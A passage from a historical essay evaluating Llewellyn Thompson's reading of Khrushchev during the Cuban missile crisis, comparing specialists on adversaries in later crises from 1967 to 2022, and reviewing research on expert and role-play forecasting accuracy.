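- In a confidential letter to Kennedy on October 28, Khrushchev took up the Turkish offer and said that he had made his public proposals with it in mind.
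- In his memoirs he called Dobrynin's report the climax of the crisis.
- His aide Oleg Troyanovsky remembered taking down the report over the telephone during the October 28 meeting and reading it to those present, so Khrushchev may have heard it before he finished his public letter.
- Gromyko (1962) instructed Dobrynin to tell Robert Kennedy that his thoughts had found "understanding" in Moscow.

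Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Stein, political scientists whose commentary the archive printed with the cable, argue that warning and concession together succeeded where threats alone might have failed.

Khrushchev also tried to get the promise on paper. Dobrynin (1962), in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin*, reported on October 30 that Robert Kennedy had confirmed the understanding but would not put it in writing. According to Blanton's introduction, Kennedy handed back Khrushchev's letter and explained that such a document could do irreparable harm to his political career if it ever appeared. Khrushchev had already agreed to remove his missiles, so he had no need to press for a written promise unless he valued what it promised.

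Khrushchev's talk with Novotný is weaker evidence that Thompson was right than it first appears. "Our main aim was to save Cuba, to save the Cuban revolution," Khrushchev said, which is close to the line Thompson had predicted. He claimed that the Soviets had backed down on Turkey because it was too remote from Cuba, and because Kennedy would have had to consult NATO while the danger grew. But he had to keep the assurance on Turkey secret, and he would probably have told Novotný much the same thing whether or not it had influenced him. His point about NATO also resembles what Robert Kennedy had told Dobrynin.

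Khrushchev had most likely decided to withdraw the missiles before he learned of the assurance. The assurance then made the decision easier to defend and keep to. He retreated mainly because he thought war might be hours away. He boasted about the pledge afterward, as Thompson had said he could. Nobody can tell whether being able to boast would have been enough for him without Castro's letter or the loss of the U-2.

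Thompson was apparently wrong that any sign of interest in a deal over Turkey would make Khrushchev hold out for more. Robert Kennedy gave a very clear sign, and Khrushchev announced the withdrawal within a day. But the offer was private and came with a warning, so this does not show how Khrushchev would have reacted to a public one. President Kennedy was partly right in predicting that Khrushchev would bring up Turkey again, but Khrushchev did so only after agreeing to give up the missiles.

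### Whether the missiles were really about Berlin

Zelikow still defends Thompson's view that the missiles were mainly meant for a showdown over Berlin, and his case rests on timing. The Soviets expected to finish the missile bases in November 1962, the same month they were threatening to settle Berlin. On July 1 the Presidium discussed the missile deployment, turned to Berlin, and then returned to the missiles. Zelikow thinks Khrushchev more likely connected the two plans than pursued them side by side without noticing the overlap.

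In May 1962, with Thompson in the room, Khrushchev complained angrily to Kennedy's press secretary, Pierre Salinger, about a magazine article by Stewart Alsop on American nuclear superiority and Berlin. By Khrushchev's own account, the idea of putting missiles in Cuba came to him the following week. In September he told Stewart Udall, Kennedy's interior secretary, that Americans could no longer spank the Soviets like a little boy, and that he would leave Berlin alone until November. He did not make the threatened move on Berlin after the crisis.

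Other historians reject the idea that the missiles were about Berlin. Don Munton and David Welch call it "by far the least plausible" explanation because no document or testimony links the two. When Khrushchev formally proposed the deployment in May, the Presidium's agenda item was about helping Cuba. The CPSU Central Committee's *Presidium Protocol 60* (1962) records him saying, on the night Kennedy announced the quarantine, that the Soviets had wanted to "intimidate and restrain the USA" over Cuba. He told Novotný that both sides had talked about Berlin to draw attention away from Cuba, which is the reverse of Thompson's explanation.

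Khrushchev's words to Novotný are weak evidence, since by then defending Cuba was the only aim he could claim to have achieved. His words to the Presidium are better evidence because he was speaking privately, before he had lost anything. Zelikow suspects that defending Cuba was largely a cover story. He points out that Kennedy had decided in March not to invade, and that Cuban intelligence did not expect an invasion. But the Americans were running a covert campaign against Castro, Operation Mongoose, and McNamara said in 1989, after reading its files, that a Cuban leader might well have expected an invasion.

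Aleksandr Fursenko and Naftali, who worked with Soviet records closed to most scholars, take a middle position. In Zelikow's summary, Khrushchev first saw the missiles as a remedy for all his problems, and Berlin became more central later in the summer. In *Blundering on the brink*, Radchenko and Zubok (2023) use newly released party and military files and attribute the deployment to Khrushchev's resentment of American assertiveness in Europe and his fear that Kennedy would invade Cuba. They call the deployment a poorly thought-through gamble, which makes a carefully timed plan for Berlin somewhat harder to believe.

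The timing makes it likely that Khrushchev would have used the missiles to press his demands over Berlin. It does not show that he sent them mainly for that purpose, which is what Thompson claimed.

Thompson's view that Khrushchev sent the missiles to win in Berlin is also hard to reconcile with his advice on October 27, because a pledge about Cuba would have given Khrushchev nothing he really wanted. Thompson could still have been consistent if he thought Khrushchev only needed a respectable excuse to retreat. Zelikow seems to read Thompson this way, since he calls the pledge a "fig leaf".

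### What a strike on a missile site might have set off

Thompson treated the attack on the U-2 as Khrushchev's decision when he proposed destroying an anti-aircraft missile site. Most historians believe that deputies of General Issa Pliev, the Soviet commander in Cuba, ordered the attack without permission from Pliev or Moscow.

Thompson and Thompson record that Castro had announced the day before that Cuba would fire on American aircraft, and that Pliev later reported he would use his anti-aircraft weapons if the Americans attacked Soviet installations. The Wilson Center's *Blundering on the Brink* describes papers that the Russian defense ministry declassified in 2022, including a report on the shoot-down that the Soviet defense minister, Rodion Malinovsky, sent to Khrushchev. Malin's notes of that day's meeting contain no order to fire.

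Thompson therefore wanted to answer a signal that Khrushchev had not sent. Khrushchev's son Sergei argued in American Heritage's *The Cuban Missile Crisis as seen from the Kremlin* (2002) that neither side's leaders could accurately judge how the other would react to their actions, and here Thompson, the specialist, made the same mistake.

Nobody in the ExComm knew how dangerous an attack might be. On the night of October 22, the Presidium had discussed letting Pliev use tactical nuclear weapons (short-range weapons meant for battle) against an airborne landing. Malinovsky advised waiting, to avoid giving the Americans grounds for using nuclear weapons themselves. According to Blanton's introduction, Khrushchev then told his commanders not to use nuclear weapons without a direct order from Moscow. But the weapons were already within reach. The Aleksandrovsk, a cargo ship that the Presidium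 let continue to Cuba, carried 44 warheads for tactical cruise missiles. Each had a yield of 14 kilotons, about the same as the Hiroshima bomb.

A raid on one site probably would not have led straight to nuclear war, since the Presidium had considered using tactical weapons only against a landing. The greater danger was escalation after the raid. Khrushchev told the Presidium on October 28 that he had ordered a retaliatory strike if the Americans attacked, and Malin did not record what kind. McNamara expected any serious attack on Cuba to end in an invasion. Soviet officers on the island had also just shown that they would fire without asking Moscow.

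Thompson's other suggestion, stopping a Soviet ship, had a hidden risk too. Four Soviet submarines near the quarantine line each carried a nuclear torpedo, and American destroyers were dropping small signaling charges on them to force them to surface. Vadim Orlov, an officer aboard one of the submarines, later said that on October 27 his captain thought war had begun and ordered the nuclear torpedo armed, until a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, calmed him down.

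Thompson's supporters can reply that pressure worked, because Khrushchev demanded more when he felt safe and less when he felt threatened. But by the morning of October 28 he was already frightened enough to withdraw without a raid. If the Americans had killed a Soviet missile crew the night before, Khrushchev would have found it harder to present his withdrawal as a victory, and Thompson's advice depended on his ability to do so.

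### Thompson's claims one by one

| Thompson's claim | Soviet evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Khrushchev wrote the first letter himself | He dictated it on October 26 | Right |
| He sent it without clearances | The Presidium had endorsed the terms on October 25 | Wrong |
| His colleagues may have overruled him before the second letter | He proposed the new terms himself, and they all supported him | Wrong |
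| He raised his price because he thought the Americans were weakening | He told the Presidium they would probably not attack | Right |
| Kreisky and Lippmann gave him that idea | Malin's notes mention neither man | Undecided |
| He could drop Turkey if he could say he had saved Cuba | He said so to Novotný, but he also had the Jupiter assurance | Undecided |
| Any sign of a deal on Turkey would make him hold out | He agreed to withdraw within a day of Robert Kennedy's private offer | Wrong about a private offer, undecided about a public one |
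| The Soviets shot down the U-2 to increase the pressure | Officers in Cuba acted without Moscow's permission | Wrong |
| The missiles were mainly meant for a showdown over Berlin | The timing fits, but no document makes the connection | Undecided |
| Destroying a missile site would help bring Khrushchev back to his first terms | Kennedy never ordered it | Undecided |

Thompson judged Khrushchev himself most accurately. He understood that Khrushchev would press for more when he felt safe, and he knew what Khrushchev would need to say when he retreated. He was least accurate about decisions made by other people, such as the Presidium and the officers in Cuba, because he knew much less about them.

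The fact that the crisis ended well does not settle the undecided claims. On the evening of October 27 Kennedy sent Khrushchev a pledge, a secret concession and a warning, and at about the same time Khrushchev heard from Castro and learned about the U-2. Any of these might have been enough to make him withdraw the missiles, so the withdrawal does not show that the pledge was enough. Kennedy also disregarded Thompson's advice about Turkey and the missile site, which may be part of the reason the crisis ended well.

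Historians also disagree about how close the two sides came to war. The American Scholar's *Nuclear Folly*, a review of two histories, contrasts Theodore Voorhees, who thinks there was never much danger of nuclear war, with Serhii Plokhy, who thinks the world came very close. Allison (2022), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, writes that Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even, and that nothing historians have found since has lengthened those odds. If Voorhees is right, almost any reasonable reply to Khrushchev would have ended the crisis peacefully. If Plokhy is right, the peaceful ending depended a good deal on luck, since Orlov's captain could have fired his torpedo however accurately Thompson had read Khrushchev.

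## Specialists on the adversary in other crises

Thompson judged Khrushchev better than he judged the Presidium or the officers in Cuba, but one case cannot show whether that is typical of such specialists. In five other episodes between 1962 and 2022, leaders also heard from people who claimed to know how an adversary thought.

| Crisis | Specialist and access | Prediction before the outcome | Weight the leader gave it | Outcome |
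|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1962 | American Soviet analysts, working from reports and precedent | Nuclear missiles in Cuba unlikely | It stood as the official view, though McCone disagreed | Americans photographed the missile sites on October 14 |
| June 1967 | Thompson, again ambassador in Moscow | None recorded; he confirmed the wording of a Soviet threat | Johnson relied on the check and sent a calm reply | The fighting in Syria stopped the same day |
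| 1983–1985 | Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer spying for Britain | Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack | Margaret Thatcher acted on it; Ronald Reagan's advisers first discounted it | No war, and a long dispute over how real the fear was |
| July 1990 | Arab leaders who knew Saddam Hussein | Iraq would not invade Kuwait | George H. W. Bush avoided threatening Iraq | Iraq invaded on August 2 |
| 2021–2022 | William Burns, with secret intelligence; many Russia scholars, without it | Burns warned of an invasion; many scholars doubted it | Joe Biden adopted the warning and made it public | Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24 |

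### The analysts who thought missiles in Cuba unlikely

On September 19, 1962, the heads of the American intelligence agencies approved a Special National Intelligence Estimate, a joint forecast for the president and his advisers, on the Soviet weapons then arriving in Cuba. The CIA's Board of National Estimates, run by Sherman Kent, had prepared it. In *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, Kent (1964) reprinted the conclusions and tried to explain how his experts had gone wrong.

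The analysts judged that the Soviets mainly wanted to protect Castro's government from an American attempt to overthrow it. They thought Khrushchev might be tempted to add light bombers, submarines or short-range missiles if he believed the Americans would tolerate them. They recognized that longer-range missiles would give him a considerable military advantage, but they thought a submarine base was more likely and considered both incompatible with past Soviet practice.

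None of these analysts knew Khrushchev as Thompson did, and none had a source who could report the Presidium's decisions. They did have a great deal of institutional knowledge, and Kent describes Soviet experts from several agencies reviewing a draft that passed through eight or more stages. Without direct evidence of missiles, they relied on precedent. Kent wrote that the pattern of Soviet policy "shouted out its negative", because Khrushchev had been careful in earlier crises and must have known how strongly Americans felt about Cuba.

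Many historians would now accept the analysts' view of Khrushchev's motive. Their estimate put the defense of Castro first, while Thompson put Berlin first. But the analysts drew the wrong forecast from this motive. Kent admitted that they had not asked whether Khrushchev might think long-range missiles would protect Castro even better.

McCone, the CIA's director, thought the missiles were coming. He was a businessman with no special knowledge of the Soviet Union, and he argued that the anti-aircraft missiles the Soviets were already installing must be there to protect something more valuable. This was a good guess but not a compelling inference, since anti-aircraft missiles can also defend airfields and ports. McCone was on his honeymoon in France while the agencies prepared the estimate, and his cables to headquarters did not change it. Kennedy had heard McCone's suspicion in August and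 ordered studies of what to do if he was right, so the president did not rely wholly on the analysts.

According to *HUMINT Reports Raised Suspicions about Soviet Missiles in Cuba* (Keeley, 2022), the CIA circulated its first credible report from a human source about possible missiles on September 21, only two days after the agencies approved the estimate. The CIA's inspector general later found that, of more than a thousand reports, eight could be connected with the missiles. Kent thought two or three of these should have made the analysts hesitate, but none had arrived by September 19.

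Kent did not revise the estimate when the new evidence came in. He argued that it would have justified softening the language and adding a sentence or two about a new uncertainty, but not reversing the conclusion, and he doubted that these changes would have led anyone to act. He was probably right that a reversal was not justified. But a reader who took "unlikely" as settled would have benefited from learning that the evidence had started to shift.

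Kent's defense is weaker where he claims that events had in a way vindicated the analysts. He reasoned that they had correctly expected the Americans to react strongly, so the misjudgment was Khrushchev's. But the analysts' job was to predict what Khrushchev would do, including when he was mistaken. Kent came close to conceding this when he wrote that they had missed the decision because they "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". He also suggested that an "aberrant faction" had won a temporary victory in Moscow, although Khrushchev himself had proposed the deployment.

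Kent's critics told him that his analysts should have put themselves in the Soviet leaders' place. He replied irritably that they always tried to. He described an intelligence service that had set up a mock Kremlin staff, including some former Communists. The staff had learned the doctrine, but it was not much help in predicting Khrushchev, and they soon produced impeccably Marxist solutions that no actual Soviet leader would have considered.

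The CIA has judged the estimate more harshly than Kent did. *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates*, the CIA's collection of his essays, counts it among the greatest blunders of its kind in the history of American intelligence. Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, concludes that analysts who know about mental traps can still fall into them. Kent is a fair example, since he wrote at length about how prejudice shapes a reader's view of evidence, yet was confident that his own staff had avoided it.

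### Thompson and the hotline in 1967

The Americans and Soviets set up the hotline, a direct teletype link for written messages, after the Cuban crisis. They first used it seriously in June 1967, when Israel fought Egypt, Syria and Jordan in the Six-Day War. Thompson had gone back to Moscow as ambassador the year before, but he was in Washington that week and sat with President Lyndon Johnson in the White House Situation Room.

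Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, sent his most alarming message on Saturday, June 10, as Israeli troops advanced in Syria despite several United Nations calls for a cease-fire. He said that unless they stopped within hours, the Soviets would act on their own, which might cause a clash with the United States and lead to a "grave catastrophe". According to the State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*, Moscow sent the message at 8:48 a.m., and by 9:05 Johnson had a sight translation, one made on the spot by someone reading the Russian.

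Thompson checked the Russian text and confirmed that Kosygin had threatened steps "including military". Both Thompson and Richard Helms, then director of the CIA, recalled this check when White House staff interviewed them about the crisis. Helms also said, according to Saunders's *Memorandum for the Record*, that the men in the room spoke in the lowest voices he had ever heard at such a meeting.

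This was very different from what Thompson had done in October 1962. He was checking a text, and any colleague who read Russian could have corrected him. The check also mattered more than most predictions would have, because one mistranslated word could have made Johnson see a military threat where there was none, or miss a real one.

Thompson also interpreted Soviet motives. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he recalls being struck by how much more the Soviets seemed to mind Syria's defeat than Egypt's. He wondered aloud whether they suspected the Americans of wanting to bring down the Syrian government. The group also discussed whether Kosygin was testing them, in which case a very polite answer might look like a retreat. There is no record that Thompson predicted whether the Soviets would intervene.

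Johnson sent a calm reply at 9:30. While he was out of the room, McNamara asked whether to turn the Sixth Fleet toward the eastern Mediterranean, and Thompson and Helms were in favor. Helms pointed out that Soviet submarines were following the ships and would report the change to Moscow at once. Johnson approved the move when he returned. Thompson had again supported a show of force alongside a message that let the other side stop, but this time the show of force did not require killing anyone. Nicholas Katzenbach, the under secretary of state, had meanwhile left to press the Israeli ambassador for a cease-fire. Israel soon accepted the arrangements that the United Nations observers proposed, and the tension eased.

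Ten days later Leonid Brezhnev, the Communist Party leader, gave the Central Committee his own account, *On Soviet Policy following the Israeli Aggression in the Middle East* (Brezhnev, 1967). He said that Moscow had ordered a missile cruiser and several submarines to the Syrian coast, and that its warnings to Israel and the United States had produced the desired result. He also said it had become clear to the Soviet leaders that Israel and its backers wanted to destroy all the revolutionary Arab governments. Thompson had guessed that Moscow suspected something very similar.

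But Brezhnev had just watched his allies lose a war with Soviet weapons, and he had reason to describe an American plot and a successful Soviet response. Wilson Center's *Brezhnev's Secret Six-Day War Speech* quotes the historian Isabella Ginor, who advises reading the speech cautiously, as Brezhnev's defense of his own role. In the abridged translation, he does not mention any troops heading to Syria. So it is still unclear whether Kosygin was bluffing, but Johnson's reply would have been sensible either way.

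There was also a small example that week of the misunderstandings a specialist can prevent. The American operators addressed Johnson's first hotline message to "Comrade Kosygin" because they had asked their Soviet counterparts what to call him. Dobrynin, who was at the Moscow end, told Thompson afterward that the Soviets had wondered whether the president was mocking them. He knew Americans well enough to guess what had happened.

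### Gordievsky's report that Moscow was afraid

Oleg Gordievsky, a Soviet KGB officer who had spied for Britain since 1974, arrived in London in June 1982 as deputy head of the KGB station. There he saw the instructions for Operation RYAN, which the KGB had begun in 1981 to look for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. RYAN was an acronym from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack".

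According to *A Cold War Conundrum*, a CIA study (Fischer, 1997), Moscow wanted officers to watch for such things as lights burning late in government offices, mass slaughter of cattle, and rising prices at blood banks. Headquarters apparently did not know that British blood donors are not paid.

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual command exercise in which officers practiced releasing nuclear weapons. According to Gordievsky, KGB headquarters cabled its stations in Western Europe on November 8 or 9, wrongly reporting that American forces had gone on alert and offering as one explanation that the countdown to a surprise attack had begun. He later argued that the world had come closer to nuclear war than at any time since the Cuban crisis.

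Gordievsky had better access than anyone else in this comparison, since he was reading the adversary's secret orders. But he worked in London, not in the Kremlin. He could prove that the KGB had been told to look for an attack, and he inferred that the leaders expected one. Fischer notes that Gordievsky claimed no firsthand knowledge of why the Politburo (formerly the Presidium) had started RYAN. He was also for a long time the only Western source on the operation, and he and other KGB officers who had to carry out the orders discounted the threat.

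The records do not fit well with popular accounts in which Gordievsky's warning calmed the West in time. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots was the intelligence chief for American air forces in Europe during the exercise. In a memorandum that the State Department has published, he recalled learning on November 5 that Soviet fighter-bombers in East Germany were being armed. His commander asked whether to put American forces on a higher alert, and Perroots advised waiting because he had too little evidence. Gordievsky's reports reached him only later. He wrote that he was not sure what he would have advised if he had known then what he learned afterward.

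So no specialist contributed to American restraint during the exercise. That restraint may even have depended on Perroots not knowing that some Soviet units were preparing for the immediate use of nuclear weapons.

Gordievsky influenced what Britain did next. Unredacted's *British Documents Confirm UK Alerted US to Danger of Able Archer 83* (2013) describes a March 1984 report in which British intelligence reached "no firm conclusion" but could not rule out that some Soviet officials had mistaken the exercise for a real threat. Robert Armstrong, the cabinet secretary, gave Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher reasons to take that possibility seriously: the Soviets had reacted over a major holiday, with actual alerts as well as war games, and only in the part of Europe where NATO was exercising.

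Thatcher told her officials to raise the matter urgently with the Americans. By May they had drafted a proposal for NATO to notify the Soviets routinely of exercises involving nuclear weapons. One official remarked that, whether or not the report was reliable, it had prompted people to think about the advantages of such measures. This was a sound use of a specialist nobody could fully check, because notification might prevent a disaster if Gordievsky was right and would do little harm otherwise.

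Officials in Washington were more skeptical. In May and August 1984, American analysts wrote that they "believe strongly" that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict, and they treated the Soviet talk of war as propaganda. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, recalled in 1988 that Reagan had thought the Soviets were either strangely paranoid or pretending to be afraid, and that neither possibility should sway him. McFarlane denied that Gordievsky had caused Reagan's turn toward diplomacy, which he said the president had planned all along.

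Reagan may have been less sure than McFarlane remembered. In talking points from early 1984, published by the National Security Archive, he asks his ambassador in Moscow whether Soviet leaders really feared the United States or were just "huffing and puffing".

After Gordievsky escaped from the Soviet Union in the summer of 1985, he gave the British a fuller account, with KGB documents. His influence was probably greatest after that, when he informally advised Thatcher and Reagan and encouraged them to take the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, seriously as a reformer.

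In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders with access to secret files, reviewed the episode. It concluded that the 1984 analysts had been far too categorical, had explained away inconvenient facts, and had not told readers the consequences of being wrong. The panel thought the United States might inadvertently have put relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger".

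The State Department's historians are more cautious, writing that nobody can tell from the available evidence whether the Soviet leaders believed an attack was coming. Fischer thinks the fear was genuine but exaggerated. He cites Sergei Tarasenko, a former Soviet foreign ministry official who was shown a KGB paper in late 1983 reporting that the Americans had prepared everything for a first strike. The best-supported conclusion is that Gordievsky was right about the orders and at least partly right about the fear. His claim about how near the world came to war is much less certain.

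### The leaders who knew Saddam Hussein

In July 1990 Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, accused Kuwait of driving down the price of oil and stealing from a shared oil field, and moved large forces to the border. President Bush and his advisers had little direct contact with him, so they listened to Arab leaders who did. President Hosni Mubarak of Egypt went to Baghdad on July 24 and said afterward that Saddam would not attack. King Hussein of Jordan also told Bush the quarrel would not end in fighting. Both men advised Washington to leave the matter to the Arabs.

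On July 25 Saddam summoned April Glaspie, the American ambassador, who had never met with him privately. She reported that Saddam had told Mubarak nothing would happen before Iraqi and Kuwaiti officials met, or afterward if the talks offered some hope. She recommended easing off public criticism of Iraq while the talks went on. Bush sent Saddam a friendly message three days later. The talks failed on August 1, and Iraq invaded early the next morning.

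Mubarak afterward accused Saddam of lying to him, while Saddam insisted that he had promised only to wait for the talks. If Glaspie reported him accurately, both were partly right. Saddam surely meant to mislead his visitors, but he attached a condition to his promise. That condition was lost as one leader passed the reassurance to another, and by the end of July Washington was hearing only that he would not invade.

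American analysts who looked mainly at the troops did better. Charles Allen, the CIA's officer responsible for warning of attacks, raised the alarm in late July. Patrick Lang, the Defense Intelligence Agency's chief analyst for the Middle East, concluded on July 30 that Saddam had moved far more force than he needed for a bluff. Other officials saw the same troops but thought he was more likely bargaining, and expected him to seize an oil field or a couple of islands at most. Assurances from people who knew him supported that view.

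It is hard to know how much those assurances changed. Bush had few forces in the region, and neither Kuwait nor Saudi Arabia had asked him for a large deployment. But he could have warned Saddam plainly, and his Arab friends gave him a reason not to.

### Burns and the scholars before the invasion of Ukraine

William Burns had been ambassador in Moscow from 2005 to 2008 and had dealt with Vladimir Putin for years when Biden made him director of the CIA in 2021. His position was then about as close to Thompson's as anyone's in the government. He could also read what American intelligence had collected on Russian war plans, an advantage Thompson did not have during the Cuban missile crisis.

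In early November 2021, Biden sent Burns to Moscow to tell the Russians what the Americans had learned and the consequences they would face if they invaded. Putin was in Sochi and spoke to him by telephone. In a speech the following April, Burns said that Putin had been leaning strongly toward war but did not seem to have made an irreversible decision, and that the conversation had left Burns more worried. He therefore treated Putin's words as further evidence about a plan he already knew of. In January he went to Kyiv and warned President Volodymyr Zelensky that the Russians intended to seize an airport near the capital.

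Many scholars of Russia thought a full invasion unlikely, for reasons Kent would have recognized. Putin had used force before, in Georgia in 2008 and in Ukraine since 2014, but in limited operations that he could deny or end quickly. They reasoned that trying to conquer a country of some forty million people would be ruinous for Russia, and that he could get something by keeping his troops on the border and making demands. Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* in March 2022 that French intelligence had reasoned similarly. The scholars were largely right about the damage, but wrong to assume that Putin saw it too.

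Biden accepted the warning and began releasing intelligence about the Russian plans. He did not deter Putin, but he made it harder for Russia to invent a pretext and gave allies time to prepare sanctions. American officials made a serious mistake, however, in expecting the Russian army to take Kyiv within days. Knowing Putin's intentions did little to help them predict how well his army would fight or how the Ukrainians would respond.

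### Lies, new habits and hidden plans

Kent listed the assumptions that normally make a foreign leader predictable: that he is in his right mind, cannot make capricious decisions alone, understands his country's interests and traditions, and is well informed. Kent thought forecasters went wrong when these assumptions did not hold. The list is useful because a specialist who knows a leader personally usually learns most about his temperament and habits, and rather little about whether his subordinates tell him the truth.

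Saddam and Putin consulted very few people before deciding on war. Nizar al-Khazraji, the Iraqi army's chief of staff, said later that he learned of the invasion of Kuwait after it had begun. The *Financial Times* reported in 2023 that Sergei Lavrov, Putin's foreign minister, had heard of the invasion of Ukraine only hours beforehand. Khrushchev consulted more widely, but he did not tell Dobrynin, his own ambassador in Washington, about the missiles in Cuba. A foreigner who knows a leader's foreign minister or army chief personally is unlikely to learn of a plan from them if they have not been told about it.

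Meeting the leader can make matters worse, because he knows why the visitor has come and can mislead him. Saddam used Mubarak to calm the Americans. In July 1962 Khrushchev complained to Thompson about American bases and said nothing of the missiles he had already decided to send to Cuba. In February 2022 French President Emmanuel Macron left a long meeting with Putin believing Putin had assured him that Russia would not escalate. Each acquaintance could honestly report what he had heard, which made the deception more effective.

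Kent's analysts and the Russia scholars were misled even though no one lied to them. They assumed that a leader who had been cautious would stay cautious, although he may have been cautious only because the risks had looked bad to him at the time. Stalin made the same mistake in 1941. Fischer recounts that he dismissed detailed warnings of the German invasion, partly because he assumed that Hitler would not fight on two fronts or attack without an ultimatum.

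Fischer thinks that Soviet leaders then overcorrected. They designed RYAN to put the worst interpretation on any evidence, and the KGB kept it running until November 1991. Gordievsky told the British that reports from the London station had reinforced the fears in Moscow, though the officers who collected them did not believe in the threat. Kent had warned against estimating by the worst case, since people who do so either lose credibility or frighten their superiors into a bad decision. Lang and Burns were right to take military preparations as seriously as habits, but a Western analyst who did the same in 1983 would have seen Soviet pilots loading weapons for an attack that did not happen.

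Specialists generally did better when they supported their reading of the adversary with evidence that others could examine. Mubarak had only Saddam's word, whereas Thompson had the Russian text in 1967 and Burns had intelligence on the invasion plans. Gordievsky could produce the KGB's instructions, which let skeptics argue about what they meant.

### Why these cases are a poor sample

These five episodes are a skewed sample. Historians write about Cuba in 1962, Kuwait and Ukraine because a government was surprised or because someone who had been ignored turned out to be right. They rarely write about an ambassador who correctly reports that a leader is blustering when nothing then happens. Kent claimed that formal estimates had correctly predicted a foreign government's behavior in hundreds of cases. He was defending his office and listed none of them, but he was surely right that the successes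 greatly outnumber the well-known failures.

The famous successes are misleading too. People remember McCone's suspicion because the Soviets did put missiles in Cuba. Other officials have had similar hunches that proved wrong, but nobody has a list of them, so we cannot tell whether McCone had good judgment or just happened to be right when he suspected the worst.

A warning can also be hard to judge afterward because it may change what happens. If Putin had called off the invasion after Biden made Russia's plans public, many people would have concluded that Burns had raised a false alarm. In 1983 NATO did not attack and the Soviets did not strike first, so no one can tell from the outcome whether Gordievsky exaggerated the danger.

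Secrecy distorts the sample further. Gordievsky's work is well known because he escaped and wrote books, while agents who stayed hidden or were caught left much less evidence. The National Security Archive fought for twelve years to get the 1990 review of the war scare released. The files on other specialists, including some who were badly wrong, may still be closed.

The most serious gap in the evidence concerns nuclear crises, because all of those that historians can study ended without nuclear war. If a specialist's mistake had led to one, the records of it might not have survived.

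## How much weight one specialist's prediction can bear

Historians cannot say how often adversary specialists are right, because nobody has kept a record of both their correct and incorrect forecasts. Forecasting researchers partly avoid this problem by asking many people the same questions and counting the correct answers. The experts in these studies did badly, but unlike Thompson, most of them did not know the people whose decisions they had to predict.

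### Experts, students and role-players

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *The Ombudsman*, compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices about eight real conflicts. Each forecaster read an account of a conflict and picked the decision that the parties would make. The experts picked correctly 32% of the time and the undergraduate novices 29%, while random guessing would have been right 28% of the time. *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, mentions two of the cases: a disguised version of a 1970s border dispute between Iraq and Syria, and a dispute then under way between football players and management.

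The experts had almost no advantage, but their 32% accuracy is a rough estimate. It represents about 34 correct answers out of 106 forecasts, so their true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 23% to 41%, and the study covered only eight conflicts. The disguise also removed the knowledge of particular leaders that Thompson relied on, since an expert who knew the Iraqi leaders could not use that knowledge without recognizing them. The study shows how well people who understand conflict in general can reason from a written summary. Bundy, Nitze and Dillon were doing something similar on the morning of October 27, when they guessed at Moscow's motives from the text of a letter.

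In *Role Thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) tested the common advice to stand in the other person's shoes. They asked 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, and 103 second-year students to think about how each party in a conflict would see the situation before predicting what it would decide. This did not make their forecasts about nine conflicts more accurate (101 from the first group and 107 from the second). But when groups of novices acted out the same conflicts with one another, their decisions matched the real ones 60% of the time.

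This is probably because what one side does in a conflict depends on what the other side offers and how. A person thinking alone has to imagine both sides of the exchange, while a role-player responds to someone who wants something different. Knowledge at Wharton's *Role Playing as a Forecasting Tool* describes a simpler version of role-playing for business, in which people play a company's buyers and say how they would react to a higher price.

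The 60% calls for caution because Armstrong had been researching the method since the mid-1970s and already favored it, and because nine conflicts is a small sample. The example of Kent's mock Kremlin staff also suggests that role-players can learn a part so well that they stop resembling the people they are playing. The October 27 transcripts show no role-play in which one person took the part of the Presidium and another took Washington's. The closest thing is Thompson's imitation of the Soviets that evening, in which he supplied both sides himself.

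The psychologist Philip Tetlock reported the best-known study of political forecasting in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over about two decades he collected forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. He usually asked them for the probabilities that something would stay the same, increase or decrease. As a group they were barely more accurate than a forecaster who gave all three outcomes the same probability, and less accurate than simple rules that extended recent trends. *Comment*, a reply to Green and Armstrong subtitled "Experts who don't know they don't know", says their conclusion "comes as no surprise" after Tetlock, who suggested that avid New York Times readers should be able to do about as well as the experts.

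Tetlock also found that experts who explained everything with one big idea predicted less well than those who drew on several ideas and often qualified their claims. Thompson did some of each, since he hedged most of his predictions but relied heavily on the Soviet quarrel with China. But most of Tetlock's questions were about events years away, while Kennedy needed to know what Khrushchev would do in the next day or two.

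### What people know about those close to them

No study seems to have scored the predictions of diplomats who know a foreign leader personally. The nearest substitute is research on how well people predict the opinions of their spouses and partners.

*Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments on whether deliberately taking another person's point of view helps people understand that person better. The earlier ones used tests such as telling a genuine smile from a fake one. In most of the later ones, participants predicted the tastes and opinions of a stranger or a partner. When 336 people were told about experiments of this kind, about two thirds expected perspective-taking to help.

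Across the 25 experiments, people told to take the other person's perspective were less accurate than people given no such instruction, by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. This effect is small, and it does not mean that nobody can understand anybody else. The comparison group may also have been imagining the other person's view without being told to. The experiments suggest that trying harder to imagine a mind adds little without new information about it.

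The last experiment tested a way of getting new information. The researchers recruited 104 couples, together for ten years on average, and asked one partner in each to predict how the other would rate 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. A random guesser would get about three exactly right.

| What the predictor did first | Correct out of 20 | Thought they had correct |
|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy they liked | 4.90 | 12.60 |
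| Wrote for five minutes about a day in the partner's life | 3.95 | 13.48 |
| Asked the partner about half the statements | 7.43 or 6.35, depending on which half | 14.45 or 13.53 |
| Asked the partner about all the statements | 8.60 | 14.80 |

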